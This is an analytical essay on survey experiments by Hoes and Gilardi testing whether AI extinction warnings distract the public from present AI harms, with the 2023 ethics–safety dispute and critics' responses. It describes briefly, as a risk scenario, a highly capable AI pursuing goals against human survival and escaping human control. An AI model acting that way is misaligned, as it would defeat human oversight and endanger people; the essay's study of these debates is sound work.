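# Does talk of AI extinction distract from present harms? Hoes and Gilardi's survey experiments

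## The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity makes people less concerned about the harm AI already does (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, headlines about AI catastrophe led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing one, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms.

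Researchers and advocates had been arguing about whether extinction warnings distract from present harms since 2023, before Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim. They did so mostly in opinion pieces, interviews and social media posts, and few of them had looked for evidence either way.

### Two kinds of risk and two camps

Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Extinction gets most of the attention, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to it. In the first, people cause a disaster with AI, either deliberately, such as by designing a pathogen, or by accident. In the second, which the literature discusses more, an AI system far more capable than people pursues goals that conflict with human survival, and nobody can stop it.

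Immediate harms are harms AI already causes or is close to causing. The standard examples are bias in automated decisions, misinformation, deepfakes and job loss. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender add wrongful arrests and wage theft by software that manages workers.

The AI ethics camp consists of researchers and advocates who work mainly on immediate harms, and the AI safety camp of those who work mainly on catastrophic and existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the two camps' research as running along "two largely parallel tracks". Relations between the camps are poor. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who went to OpenAI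 in 2022 to work on safety, had assumed the two names meant roughly the same thing, and then learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks the remark is exaggerated but truer than it should be. He also objects to the common labels "near-term" and "long-term", since many of the people worried about extinction think the decisive developments could come within a few years.

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to immediate harms.

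### How the dispute sharpened in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 33,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepted that the long-term concerns were valid, but complained in a tweet that Techdirt reproduced that they had been "strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms". In May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn of AI's dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to focus on "problems of today".

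On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a critical reply published the next day, asked whether the threat was as pressing as nuclear war or climate change. It also said that any industry leader who thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down the data centers at once.

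Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, also replied, describing a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that served to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation needs to solve. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) reprints the remark. In June *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In October Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The complaint also came from outside the ethics camp. In November Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems.

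The philosopher Huw Price answered *Nature*, first in a July 2023 draft, Price and Connelly's *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and then in a journal article, Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues from risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, so people who want to set extinction aside carry the heavier burden of proof. He uses commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper bound on acceptable risk. He adds that regulators will have to deal with both extinction risk and present harms anyway. This is a good reply to the editors' dismissal of the warnings as "fearmongering narratives", but a weaker one to the distraction claim. Extinction could deserve attention and still draw it away from people harmed by biased algorithms, and a principle of risk management cannot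 settle whether it does.

Häggström expected the two camps to accuse each other about equally, but found that calls for the other side to step back came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp". He is not neutral, but Brauner and Chan (2023) fit his description. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they take extinction seriously and say people should discuss present harms too. An ethics researcher could answer that only the side losing attention has reason to complain.

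The dispute has continued. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) includes the charge that a focus on humanity's survival looks neutral but "directs attention onto imagined catastrophes". In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) still describe tension between the camps in AI governance and public debate.

### What "distraction" covers

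Critics who say extinction warnings distract from present harms have made at least five different claims. One is that people who hear about extinction then worry less about bias or deepfakes. Three others are that news organizations run fewer stories on present harms, that lawmakers do less about them, and that funders and researchers take their money and time elsewhere. The fifth is that AI companies benefit, because talk of all-powerful machines attracts investors and draws regulators away from the products already on sale. This last claim could be true even if nobody's concern about present harms had fallen.

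Most of the critics had institutions in mind. Whittaker spoke of regulation, and Buolamwini of resources and legislation. Price quotes *Nature*'s editors, who argued that the specter of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

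Some versions of the claim mention the public. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports on ethicists who criticize tech leaders for monopolizing the discussion, and says reporters do the public a disservice by inviting those leaders' predictions. The broadest version is in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They write that extinction talk could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers, and they expect it to distort research funding and corporate priorities as well. But few critics spelled out the claim that reading about extinction makes an ordinary person care less about deepfakes.

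*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether extinction warnings distract from present harms in agenda-setting, funding and regulation. The individual result still matters for institutions, because elected politicians and newspapers respond to what the public cares about. If public concern about present harms holds steady, extinction warnings can't distract institutions by weakening it. They could still distract institutions in other ways, since a legislature can spend a session on extinction without any voter having changed their mind about bias.

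### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues took the criticism that had appeared in the press and rebuilt it as a formal argument. The preprint dates from January 2025, and Swoboda and colleagues published the journal version in March 2026. The argument starts from four alleged effects of talk about existential risk:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
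3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
4. Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.

The argument's final premise is that if talk of existential risk has these four effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. It follows that such talk does distract. None of the four effects concerns what ordinary people worry about.

Since the conclusion follows from the premises, an opponent has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether the effect would pull effort away from present harms. Their main objection is that nobody has shown that this talk caused the effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investors and also raised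 the fears. Executives have long dominated policy discussion in other industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down, so the prominence of AI executives probably reflects the power they already had.

On companies, they cite a February 2024 news report that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called biased and inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". They add that Google took the image feature offline. On lawmakers, they note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models.

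They also reject the bridging premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum and relying on Grunewald's late-2023 forum analysis of search, policy and funding data. They concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, one view of AI risk might favor cleaning bias out of training data, while another might imply that this would do little good.

The objection about causation is fair, since the critics mostly asserted the effects. But their failure to demonstrate the effects is not evidence that there are none, and some of the counterexamples are weak. One company's response to one embarrassing product is weak evidence of how the industry frames the debate. Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, but California's legislature had already spent time passing it, and the critics complain partly about lost legislative time. Risto Uuk, the second author, also works at the Future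 of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and so has a stake in the answer.

### Finite attention or spreading concern

Much of the disagreement is about how concern over extinction affects concern over present harms. The Noema essay makes the fullest case that one displaces the other. Richards and colleagues observe that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many dangers. Attention is also limited, and because people take cues from one another about where to direct it, a whole society can end up focused on the same issue. On this argument, making extinction a global priority must take something away from work on privacy, labor or biased decisions.

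They add that rules designed for a future superintelligence may be poorly suited to present problems. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help prevent a rogue system but could hinder transparency or efforts to prevent monopolies. They also grant that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers and the public to AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it simply diverts attention from present harms.

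Climate psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for a similar idea, that concern about the environment shrinks as other worries grow. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, note that earlier research found such an effect after the 2008 recession. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the pandemic as a harder test, tracking attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China through surveys, Twitter data and news data. As COVID-19 took up more of people's attention and worry, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not.

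Evensen and colleagues found much the same split between attention and concern in Britain. Tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent of geolocated UK tweets to 0.064 percent once the pandemic began, while the 1,858 people who answered their survey both before and during it barely changed their view of how serious climate change was. If AI works the same way, stories about extinction could displace news coverage of bias and deepfakes without making people care less about them, and a survey of people's concerns would not measure the lost coverage.

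The rival hypothesis, which psychologists call affect generalization, is that worry about one threat carries over to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* presents both hypotheses and describes the evidence as mixed. Worry is arguably more likely to spread between AI risks than between a pandemic and the climate, because the AI risks involve the same technology. Someone who has just read that AI might escape human control has a new reason to distrust the AI that screens job applications.

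Häggström considers the total attention that goes to AI safety and AI ethics. If that total is fixed, any gain for safety is an equal loss for ethics. If alarm about extinction makes people take the whole subject more seriously, the total grows, and ethics gains whenever the total grows by more than attention to safety does. This is possible even if people's overall attention is limited, because the extra attention can come from subjects other than AI. Häggström regards the direction of the effect as an empirical question.

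If worry is finite, participants in a survey experiment who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about immediate harms than participants who have read nothing. They should be more concerned if worry about one risk spreads to others.

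## The three survey experiments and their results

Hoes and Gilardi, who work at the University of Zurich, ran the three experiments between February and June 2024 and published their results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 17 April 2025.

### What participants read

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The existential-risk group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each followed by a short lead text, as in a newspaper. The immediate-risk group read five about harms such as bias, and the benefits group read five about useful things AI can do. The control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might cause. Because assignment was random, any difference in average ratings too large to be due to chance should come from the headlines.

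Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them, along with the lead texts, in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read material that differed in content but not in tone or political slant. This is sensible for an experiment, but the sober style may have made the stories less alarming than the versions newspapers had printed.

The existential-risk group read five items about AI and the control group read none, so a difference between them could come partly from thinking about AI at all. Comparing the existential-risk group with the other two headline groups would help separate that effect from the effect of reading about existential risk, but in the main text Hoes and Gilardi give regression results only for the existential-risk headlines.

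Hoes and Gilardi recruited all participants through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Nobody took part in more than one of the three studies.

### How the questions changed between studies

Study 1 ran on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 participants in the United States. In the main question, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given outcome. Hoes and Gilardi call this rating AI's perceived capability. The wording combines whether AI will cause the outcome with whether it could, so someone who thinks AI could help design a pathogen, but that governments will prevent it, could reasonably give a high or a low answer. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that the answers mixed how probable people thought an outcome was with how serious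 they thought it would be.

For Study 2, on 21 May 2024, Hoes and Gilardi split the question in two. They asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate, from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3, on 13 June, they surveyed 4,800 Americans, partly to replicate the first two studies. They asked about capability, likelihood and impact, and used both a five-point and a ten-point scale for capability so that they could compare the answers with those from Study 1.

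The number of statements each participant rated also changed. In Studies 1 and 2, each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits, so one person's rating of immediate risks might concern biased decisions and another's might concern job loss. In Study 3, every participant rated all the statements in random order, which made the ratings less dependent on chance. Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis to see which answers tended to rise and fall together. Answers about existential risks formed one cluster and answers about immediate risks another, which suggests that participants were not just expressing a general like or dislike of AI.

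Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies. Preregistration means that researchers fix their main decisions before they collect or analyze the data, as Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*. This leaves less room to search the data for a welcome result and present it as the expected one. Hoes and Gilardi registered 18 hypotheses for the first study, 27 for the second and 24 for the third, or 69 in all. Each set included the distraction hypothesis.

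### What the headlines changed

The table shows the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report in their main text for the existential-risk headlines. Each coefficient is the existential-risk group's average rating minus the control group's, in scale points. A negative coefficient for immediate risks would suggest that the headlines distract from those risks.

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. With 69 hypotheses, though, three or four results would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P value corrects for the number of tests.

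| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Coefficient | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
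| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

(Hoes and Gilardi round most P values to two decimals, so 0.00 means less than 0.005.)

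The headlines changed participants' views of existential risk only modestly. A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale is equivalent to one participant in four moving up one step and the rest not moving. The rise on the ten-point scale is not statistically significant after adjustment. This matters for the distraction hypothesis because headlines that barely change people's view of extinction are unlikely to change their view of anything else. The abstract describes the effect as increased "concerns for catastrophic risks", but the main text supports this only with the capability ratings and gives no coefficients for how likely or how significant participants thought a catastrophe was.

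Six of the seven coefficients for immediate risks are positive. Only the rise in perceived capability in Study 1 clearly remains significant after adjustment. That rise is the opposite of distraction and fits the idea that worry about one AI risk spreads to others. But Study 3 repeated the question on the same five-point scale with a larger sample, and found a smaller rise that was not significant after adjustment. The evidence that extinction headlines increase concern about present harms is therefore also weak.

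### The result that points towards distraction

In Study 2, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower than the control group did. Of the seven coefficients for immediate risks, this is the only negative one and the largest in absolute size. Its adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Hoes and Gilardi call the result a trend, which seems fair, since a value of 0.049 would have been practically the same evidence.

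Impact is also the rating where distraction seems most plausible. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity might still expect plenty of deepfakes but find them minor by comparison. The other Study 2 result fits this reading, because the same group rated immediate risks 0.36 points more likely than the control group did. However, that rise is much weaker evidence, with an adjusted P value of 0.37.

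The fall did not recur in Study 3, where the coefficient for impact was 0.11, a slight rise. The two studies' estimates differ by 0.53 points, which is about two and a half standard errors by a rough calculation from the published figures. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one sample to the next. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large between two studies measuring the same effect, although this comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

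Differences between the studies could explain some of the gap. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, and the main text does not break the results down by country. The rating task may also have mattered. In Study 2 the control group rated only one existential-risk statement. In Study 3 it rated all of them, which may have left many of its members thinking about extinction by the time they rated bias or job loss. That would make the control group more like the existential-risk group and shrink any difference between them.

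Still, the simplest explanation is that luck exaggerated the fall in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in that study, and the most striking of many results tends to overstate the true effect. Study 3 deserves more weight because it was larger and measured the ratings more fully, but it does not cancel the earlier result. Averaging the two coefficients, weighted by their approximate precision, gives a fall of between 0.15 and 0.2 points, with a margin of error that extends to about zero. These experiments therefore cannot settle whether there is a small real effect.

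### How large an effect the null results exclude

Schubert and colleagues warn against treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect, because the study may have been too insensitive to detect one. They recommend looking at the confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. Hoes and Gilardi do not print intervals for their coefficients in the main text, but a coefficient and its P value are enough to estimate one.

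In Study 3, the coefficient for the effect on the rated impact of immediate risks is 0.11, with a P value of 0.45. That P value puts the estimate about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.15 (0.11 divided by 0.76). According to *On variation and uncertainty*, a statistics explainer, a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. Here it runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.40.

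This is approximate because it comes from rounded figures, but rounding could move the lower end by only about a hundredth of a point. A fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is therefore unlikely. The average would fall by 0.2 if one participant in five lowered their rating by one point. Study 3 also makes a fall as large as Study 2's 0.42 points look implausible, at least for American participants rating the full set of statements.

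The same calculation gives similar limits for the other ratings of immediate risks in Study 3. The interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.3 for likelihood, and from roughly −0.1 to 0.4 for capability on the ten-point scale. None of the three intervals includes a large average fall. But the intervals are for average effects, and an average near zero is possible even if concern fell for some people and rose for others.

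Schubert and colleagues describe a method, called equivalence testing, for handling the separate question of whether a fall of 0.2 points would matter. Researchers decide, ideally in advance, on the smallest effect they would care about, and then test whether the data rule out an effect that large. Hoes and Gilardi report no such test in the main text. Study 3 would comfortably rule out a fall that mattered if the threshold were half a point, but not if it were a tenth of a point.

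The article's title therefore claims more than the evidence supports when it states that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from immediate harms. In their results section, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. The data support that wording, as well as the stronger claim that any average effect in Study 3 was small.

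### Were participants "much more concerned" about present harms?

The abstract's other main finding is that people are "much more concerned" about immediate risks than existential ones. In a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi likewise describes respondents as "much more worried about present risks".

The ratings in Study 3 are less clear-cut. Participants rated existential risks significantly lower than immediate risks on capability and likelihood, but about the same on impact. None of the three questions asked how concerned people were, so the claim depends on treating a judgment about what AI can do, or what will probably happen, as a measure of concern.

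Likelihood is an especially awkward measure of concern. A person can think a house fire is much less likely than a burst pipe and still worry more about the fire. AI already produces biased decisions and misinformation, so anyone asked whether these will occur within ten years should give a high answer, however little they care. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the study's main result but makes this objection in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. He argues that the ratings show people think existential risk is less likely, but don't obviously show that they are less concerned about it.

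If the impact ratings are taken literally, participants thought a catastrophe for humanity would be about as significant as job loss or misinformation. Perhaps some did, but a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to rate extinction above a harm that already scores high. Participants may also have judged each harm relative to others of its kind, so that a 9 for job loss meant something different from a 9 for extinction.

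A more defensible summary is that participants thought AI was more likely to cause, and more capable of causing, immediate harms than an existential catastrophe. These judgments are compatible with greater concern about present harms, and probably related to it. But they do not show how large the difference in concern was, so they do not support "much more."

### Outcomes missing from the main text

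Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the three studies. Nine of them are the capability, likelihood and impact ratings for existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main text gives regression results for only four of these nine, the ones in the table above, and shows the others as average ratings in Study 3. It gives no results for the remaining ten outcomes:

- how participants ranked the outcomes by impact and, in Study 2, by likelihood (two outcomes)
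- whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development, and whether they signed one (two outcomes)
- support for AI governance and policies
- the importance of other societal issues
- how powerful they thought AI was, and how they felt about it (two outcomes)
- ratings concerning conspiracies, and belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI (two outcomes)

Several of these would measure distraction better than the ratings do. A participant can give every risk a 10, but in a ranking, extinction can only move up if something else moves down. Hoes and Gilardi write in their introduction that bias, misinformation and job loss remained "top priorities" for people who had read about existential threats, and the rankings would be the natural evidence for this. The petition questions are closer to a measure of behavior than the ratings are. The question about other societal issues could show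 whether extinction headlines also draw concern away from problems unrelated to AI, as the finite-worry account would predict.

The article is short and most of its 69 hypotheses concern something other than distraction, so the omission from the main text is no sign that the results were unfavorable. The appendix includes a "populated" pre-analysis plan, which is a registered plan that researchers fill in after the study. Hoes and Gilardi have also deposited their data and code in Harvard Dataverse, a public research archive. Other researchers can use them to calculate exact intervals in place of the approximate ones above and to examine British and American participants separately.

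## How both camps received the study, and what its design leaves untested

Hoes and Gilardi presented their result as a reason to stop treating existential risks and present harms as competing concerns. In the University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and Hoes said that talk of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing people's alertness to present problems. In the article, they suggest that worries about alarmist coverage of existential threats "may be exaggerated".

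Hoes was blunter on social media, writing that existential risks do not distract from immediate harms and that people "consistently prioritize current threats" over "sci-fi doom". Each camp could like part of this, because the first claim cleared the AI safety camp of a charge it had faced for two years, and the second suggested that the public shared the AI ethics camp's priorities.

The experiments support Gilardi's advice only in part. They suggest that one person can worry about both kinds of risk at once, but they did not test whether a newspaper or a parliament can give full attention to both.

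### Mowshowitz's reading

Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk very seriously, called the phrase "sci-fi doom" "beyond obnoxious". But he thought it made the result more credible, because any bias Hoes had would have pushed her towards finding distraction. That reasoning is fair for the distraction result, but it doesn't apply to the article's other main finding, that people are "much more concerned" about present harms, because someone who regards extinction as science fiction would welcome that finding. The ratings also support it less well.

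Mowshowitz calls the distraction result "rather definitive" and says anyone should have expected it. He argues that hearing about a new danger from AI doesn't usually make its other dangers look smaller. He thinks people often use the charge of distraction to make anyone who raises one concern look like an enemy of those who hold another. He allows for exceptions, such as when political attention is scarce, or when critics who hear a list of five concerns attack the weakest and ignore the other four.

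Mowshowitz also claims that the extinction headlines "clearly" increased concern about immediate harms, by at least as much as headlines about those harms did. Study 1 supports the claim of an increase, but Study 3 did not clearly replicate it. For the comparison between the two sets of headlines, he relies on a chart of average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi's main text reports no test of whether their effects differed. The extinction headlines may have increased concern, but the evidence is too weak to say that they "clearly" did.

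His stronger objection is that people can rate a risk as unlikely and still be concerned about it. He thinks the participants were right to rate extinction as less likely than harms that are already happening.

His account of Washington fits less well with his view that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. He says the interference there runs in the opposite direction, with ethics concerns "poisoning the well" for existential ones. The Trump administration and many people in Congress have come to dislike the word "safety", which he blames on its association with the ethics camp, so people who want to talk about extinction struggle to get a hearing. If he is right, ethics concerns did harm existential ones, by damaging their reputation rather than by competing for limited attention. He offers this as a political observation, without data. He also accepts that anyone with a limited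 budget for reducing AI risks has to choose between them.

### Narayanan's change of mind

Arvind Narayanan had been one of the people making the distraction argument in 2023, and his fullest statement of it is AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in reply to the pause letter. They matched each speculative danger in the letter with a present one:

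- Against deliberate disinformation campaigns they set careless reliance on AI. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them.
- Against the automation of all jobs they set the unpaid use of artists' work, and the workers who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour.
- Against the loss of control over civilization they set security flaws in existing chatbots, which attackers could exploit to steal personal data.

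They wrote that worries about extinction had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from pressing risks. They also thought that proposals like a pause distracted from harder policy choices, such as taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, Narayanan called it a "nice paper" and said he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He added that he had already changed his mind more than a year earlier, and had said so in talks and on podcasts. He distinguished distraction in individual opinions, which the experiments tested, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and said he no longer believed in either. He argued that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the safety and ethics coalitions had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

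Narayanan's retraction deserves some weight because he was giving up a position he had argued in public. But it is little evidence about the quality of the experiments, because he had changed his mind before they were published. His 2023 complaint was mostly about resources and policy debates. He addresses those in his remark about coalitions, which depends on his reading of recent politics.

He also didn't withdraw everything he had said about extinction warnings. He, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a focus on rogue AI might worsen dangers that are more likely. They wrote that the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement were calling for regulation that would "further cement their power", and they thought powerful people were a greater danger than the technology. This argument doesn't depend on distraction,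 because companies could gain power from badly designed rules even if everyone kept worrying about bias and deepfakes.

### How later research uses the result

Researchers have begun to cite the experiments as one side of an open dispute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the September 2026 review that limits the finding to individuals, contrasts that finding with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. Both claims could be true, because an official agenda can omit a harm that the public still cares about.

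The review's summary of the experiments is a little too favorable. It follows the article's abstract in reporting that extinction narratives raised concern about catastrophe "without reducing participants' concern about current harms", but omits the fall in rated impact in Study 2 and the more cautious wording in the results section.

A search of news coverage and of PubMed, a database of mainly biomedical research, found no formal reply to the article and no replication by another team. Study 3 repeated parts of the first two studies, but the same researchers ran it, using the same kind of headlines and the same recruitment platform.

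### Objections to the design

Participants read five short items once and then answered questions. Critics of extinction talk worry about years of front pages, interviews and summits, whose effect might build up too slowly for a single reading to detect. In the design's defense, if fear of extinction displaces other fears, the effect should be easiest to detect while the headlines are fresh. This defense works well against the claim that the displacement is immediate, but less well against the claim that repetition gradually changes what people care about.

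By the first study, participants had also lived through most of a year of prominent extinction coverage. If that coverage had already lowered their concern about present harms, it had done so in the control group too, and five more headlines might have added little. But participants still responded to the headlines, which led them to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe.

The experiment also did not test what happens when one story displaces another. On a real front page, a story about extinction may take the space of one about biased hiring software. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential-risk group cannot show the effect of that replacement. Comparing the existential-risk group with the immediate-risk group would come closer. If Mowshowitz reads the chart correctly, and extinction headlines raised concern about present harms at least as much as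 headlines about those harms did, then the replacement does little to reduce that concern, at least after one reading. Hoes and Gilardi's public data would allow a proper test.

Another objection is that participants rated each risk separately and could give all of them high scores. Suppose someone rates deepfakes at 8 and extinction at 5, then reads the headlines and rates both at 8. Their concern about deepfakes hasn't fallen. But if they have $50 to donate, they now have as much reason to give it to preventing extinction as to fighting deepfakes, and the rating for deepfakes doesn't show this.

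The rankings that Hoes and Gilardi collected but left out of the main text would reveal competition between concerns, but a present harm can slip down a ranking even if the person has become more worried about everything. Separate ratings are therefore a better test of the claim Hoes and Gilardi set out to examine, that people come to care less about present harms, while rankings are better for testing whether those harms lose priority.

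The study also tested only ordinary members of the public, while many critics worry more about legislators, editors and funders. There is no obvious reason to think reading about extinction affects legislators' feelings differently, but a legislator who is as worried about deepfakes as before may still devote the next committee hearing to catastrophic risk.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested that the result might hold only for people with a superficial interest in AI, since those firmly in one camp often dismiss the other. Such dismissiveness is easy to find, but it doesn't show that hearing about one risk caused people to discount the other. They may have joined a camp because they already found the other side's worries unconvincing.

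The main text also doesn't report whether reading about immediate harms lowers concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi could test this by comparing the immediate-risk group's ratings of existential risk with the control group's. The answer matters for Mowshowitz's position because he holds both that worries about AI generally reinforce each other and that the ethics camp has damaged the case for taking extinction seriously.

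Reading about extinction may not affect concern about present harms in the same way that reading about present harms affects concern about extinction. A story about extinction presents AI as powerful, which might make other damage seem plausible too. A story about a chatbot giving bad financial advice presents AI as incompetent and could make extinction seem far-fetched, while a story about AI used for surveillance might make extinction seem more plausible. The result could therefore depend on which immediate harms the headlines described.

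### The claim after September 2026

Hoes and Gilardi finished collecting data in June 2024, and extinction warnings have since reached a much larger audience. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic and formerly at OpenAI, resigned and published a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent.

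This warning came from named insiders, one of whom had just given up his job, and it included a probability, whereas the headlines in the experiments were anonymous and deliberately sober. A more frightening message could have a larger effect, but the direction isn't obvious, since stronger fear might crowd out other concerns or heighten them. Axios noted that Americans had been "souring on AI" over jobs, electricity bills and data centers long before extinction entered mainstream conversation. A new experiment would therefore start with a public already unhappy about present harms.

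Critics called the new warnings a distraction, often in the terms they had used in 2023. Natasha Lennard (2026) made this charge against executives in an opinion piece for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had just joined calls for a slowdown, and she described talk of existential risk as a "highly convenient" way for them to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum.

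Lennard accuses companies of evasion, and a survey of the public cannot confirm or refute that. But her point about timing makes it harder to believe that extinction warnings have lastingly distracted the public. By September 2026 people had been hearing prominent warnings for more than three years, and by her account opposition to present harms had grown. It might have grown faster without the warnings, but she offers no evidence of that.

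The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that the main damage from "Doomer" talk is financial and political. He thinks a decade of it has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone predicts the end of humanity. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and also argues that the "extinction fantasy" distracts from the damage AI is already doing.

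Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made participants rate AI as somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, which fits the suspicion that warnings also work as advertising. But none of the experiments was about investors, and rating AI as more dangerous is very different from deciding to invest in it. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings. A few days of stock prices are weak evidence about venture capital, but the fall doesn't fit the idea that alarm reliably brings in money.

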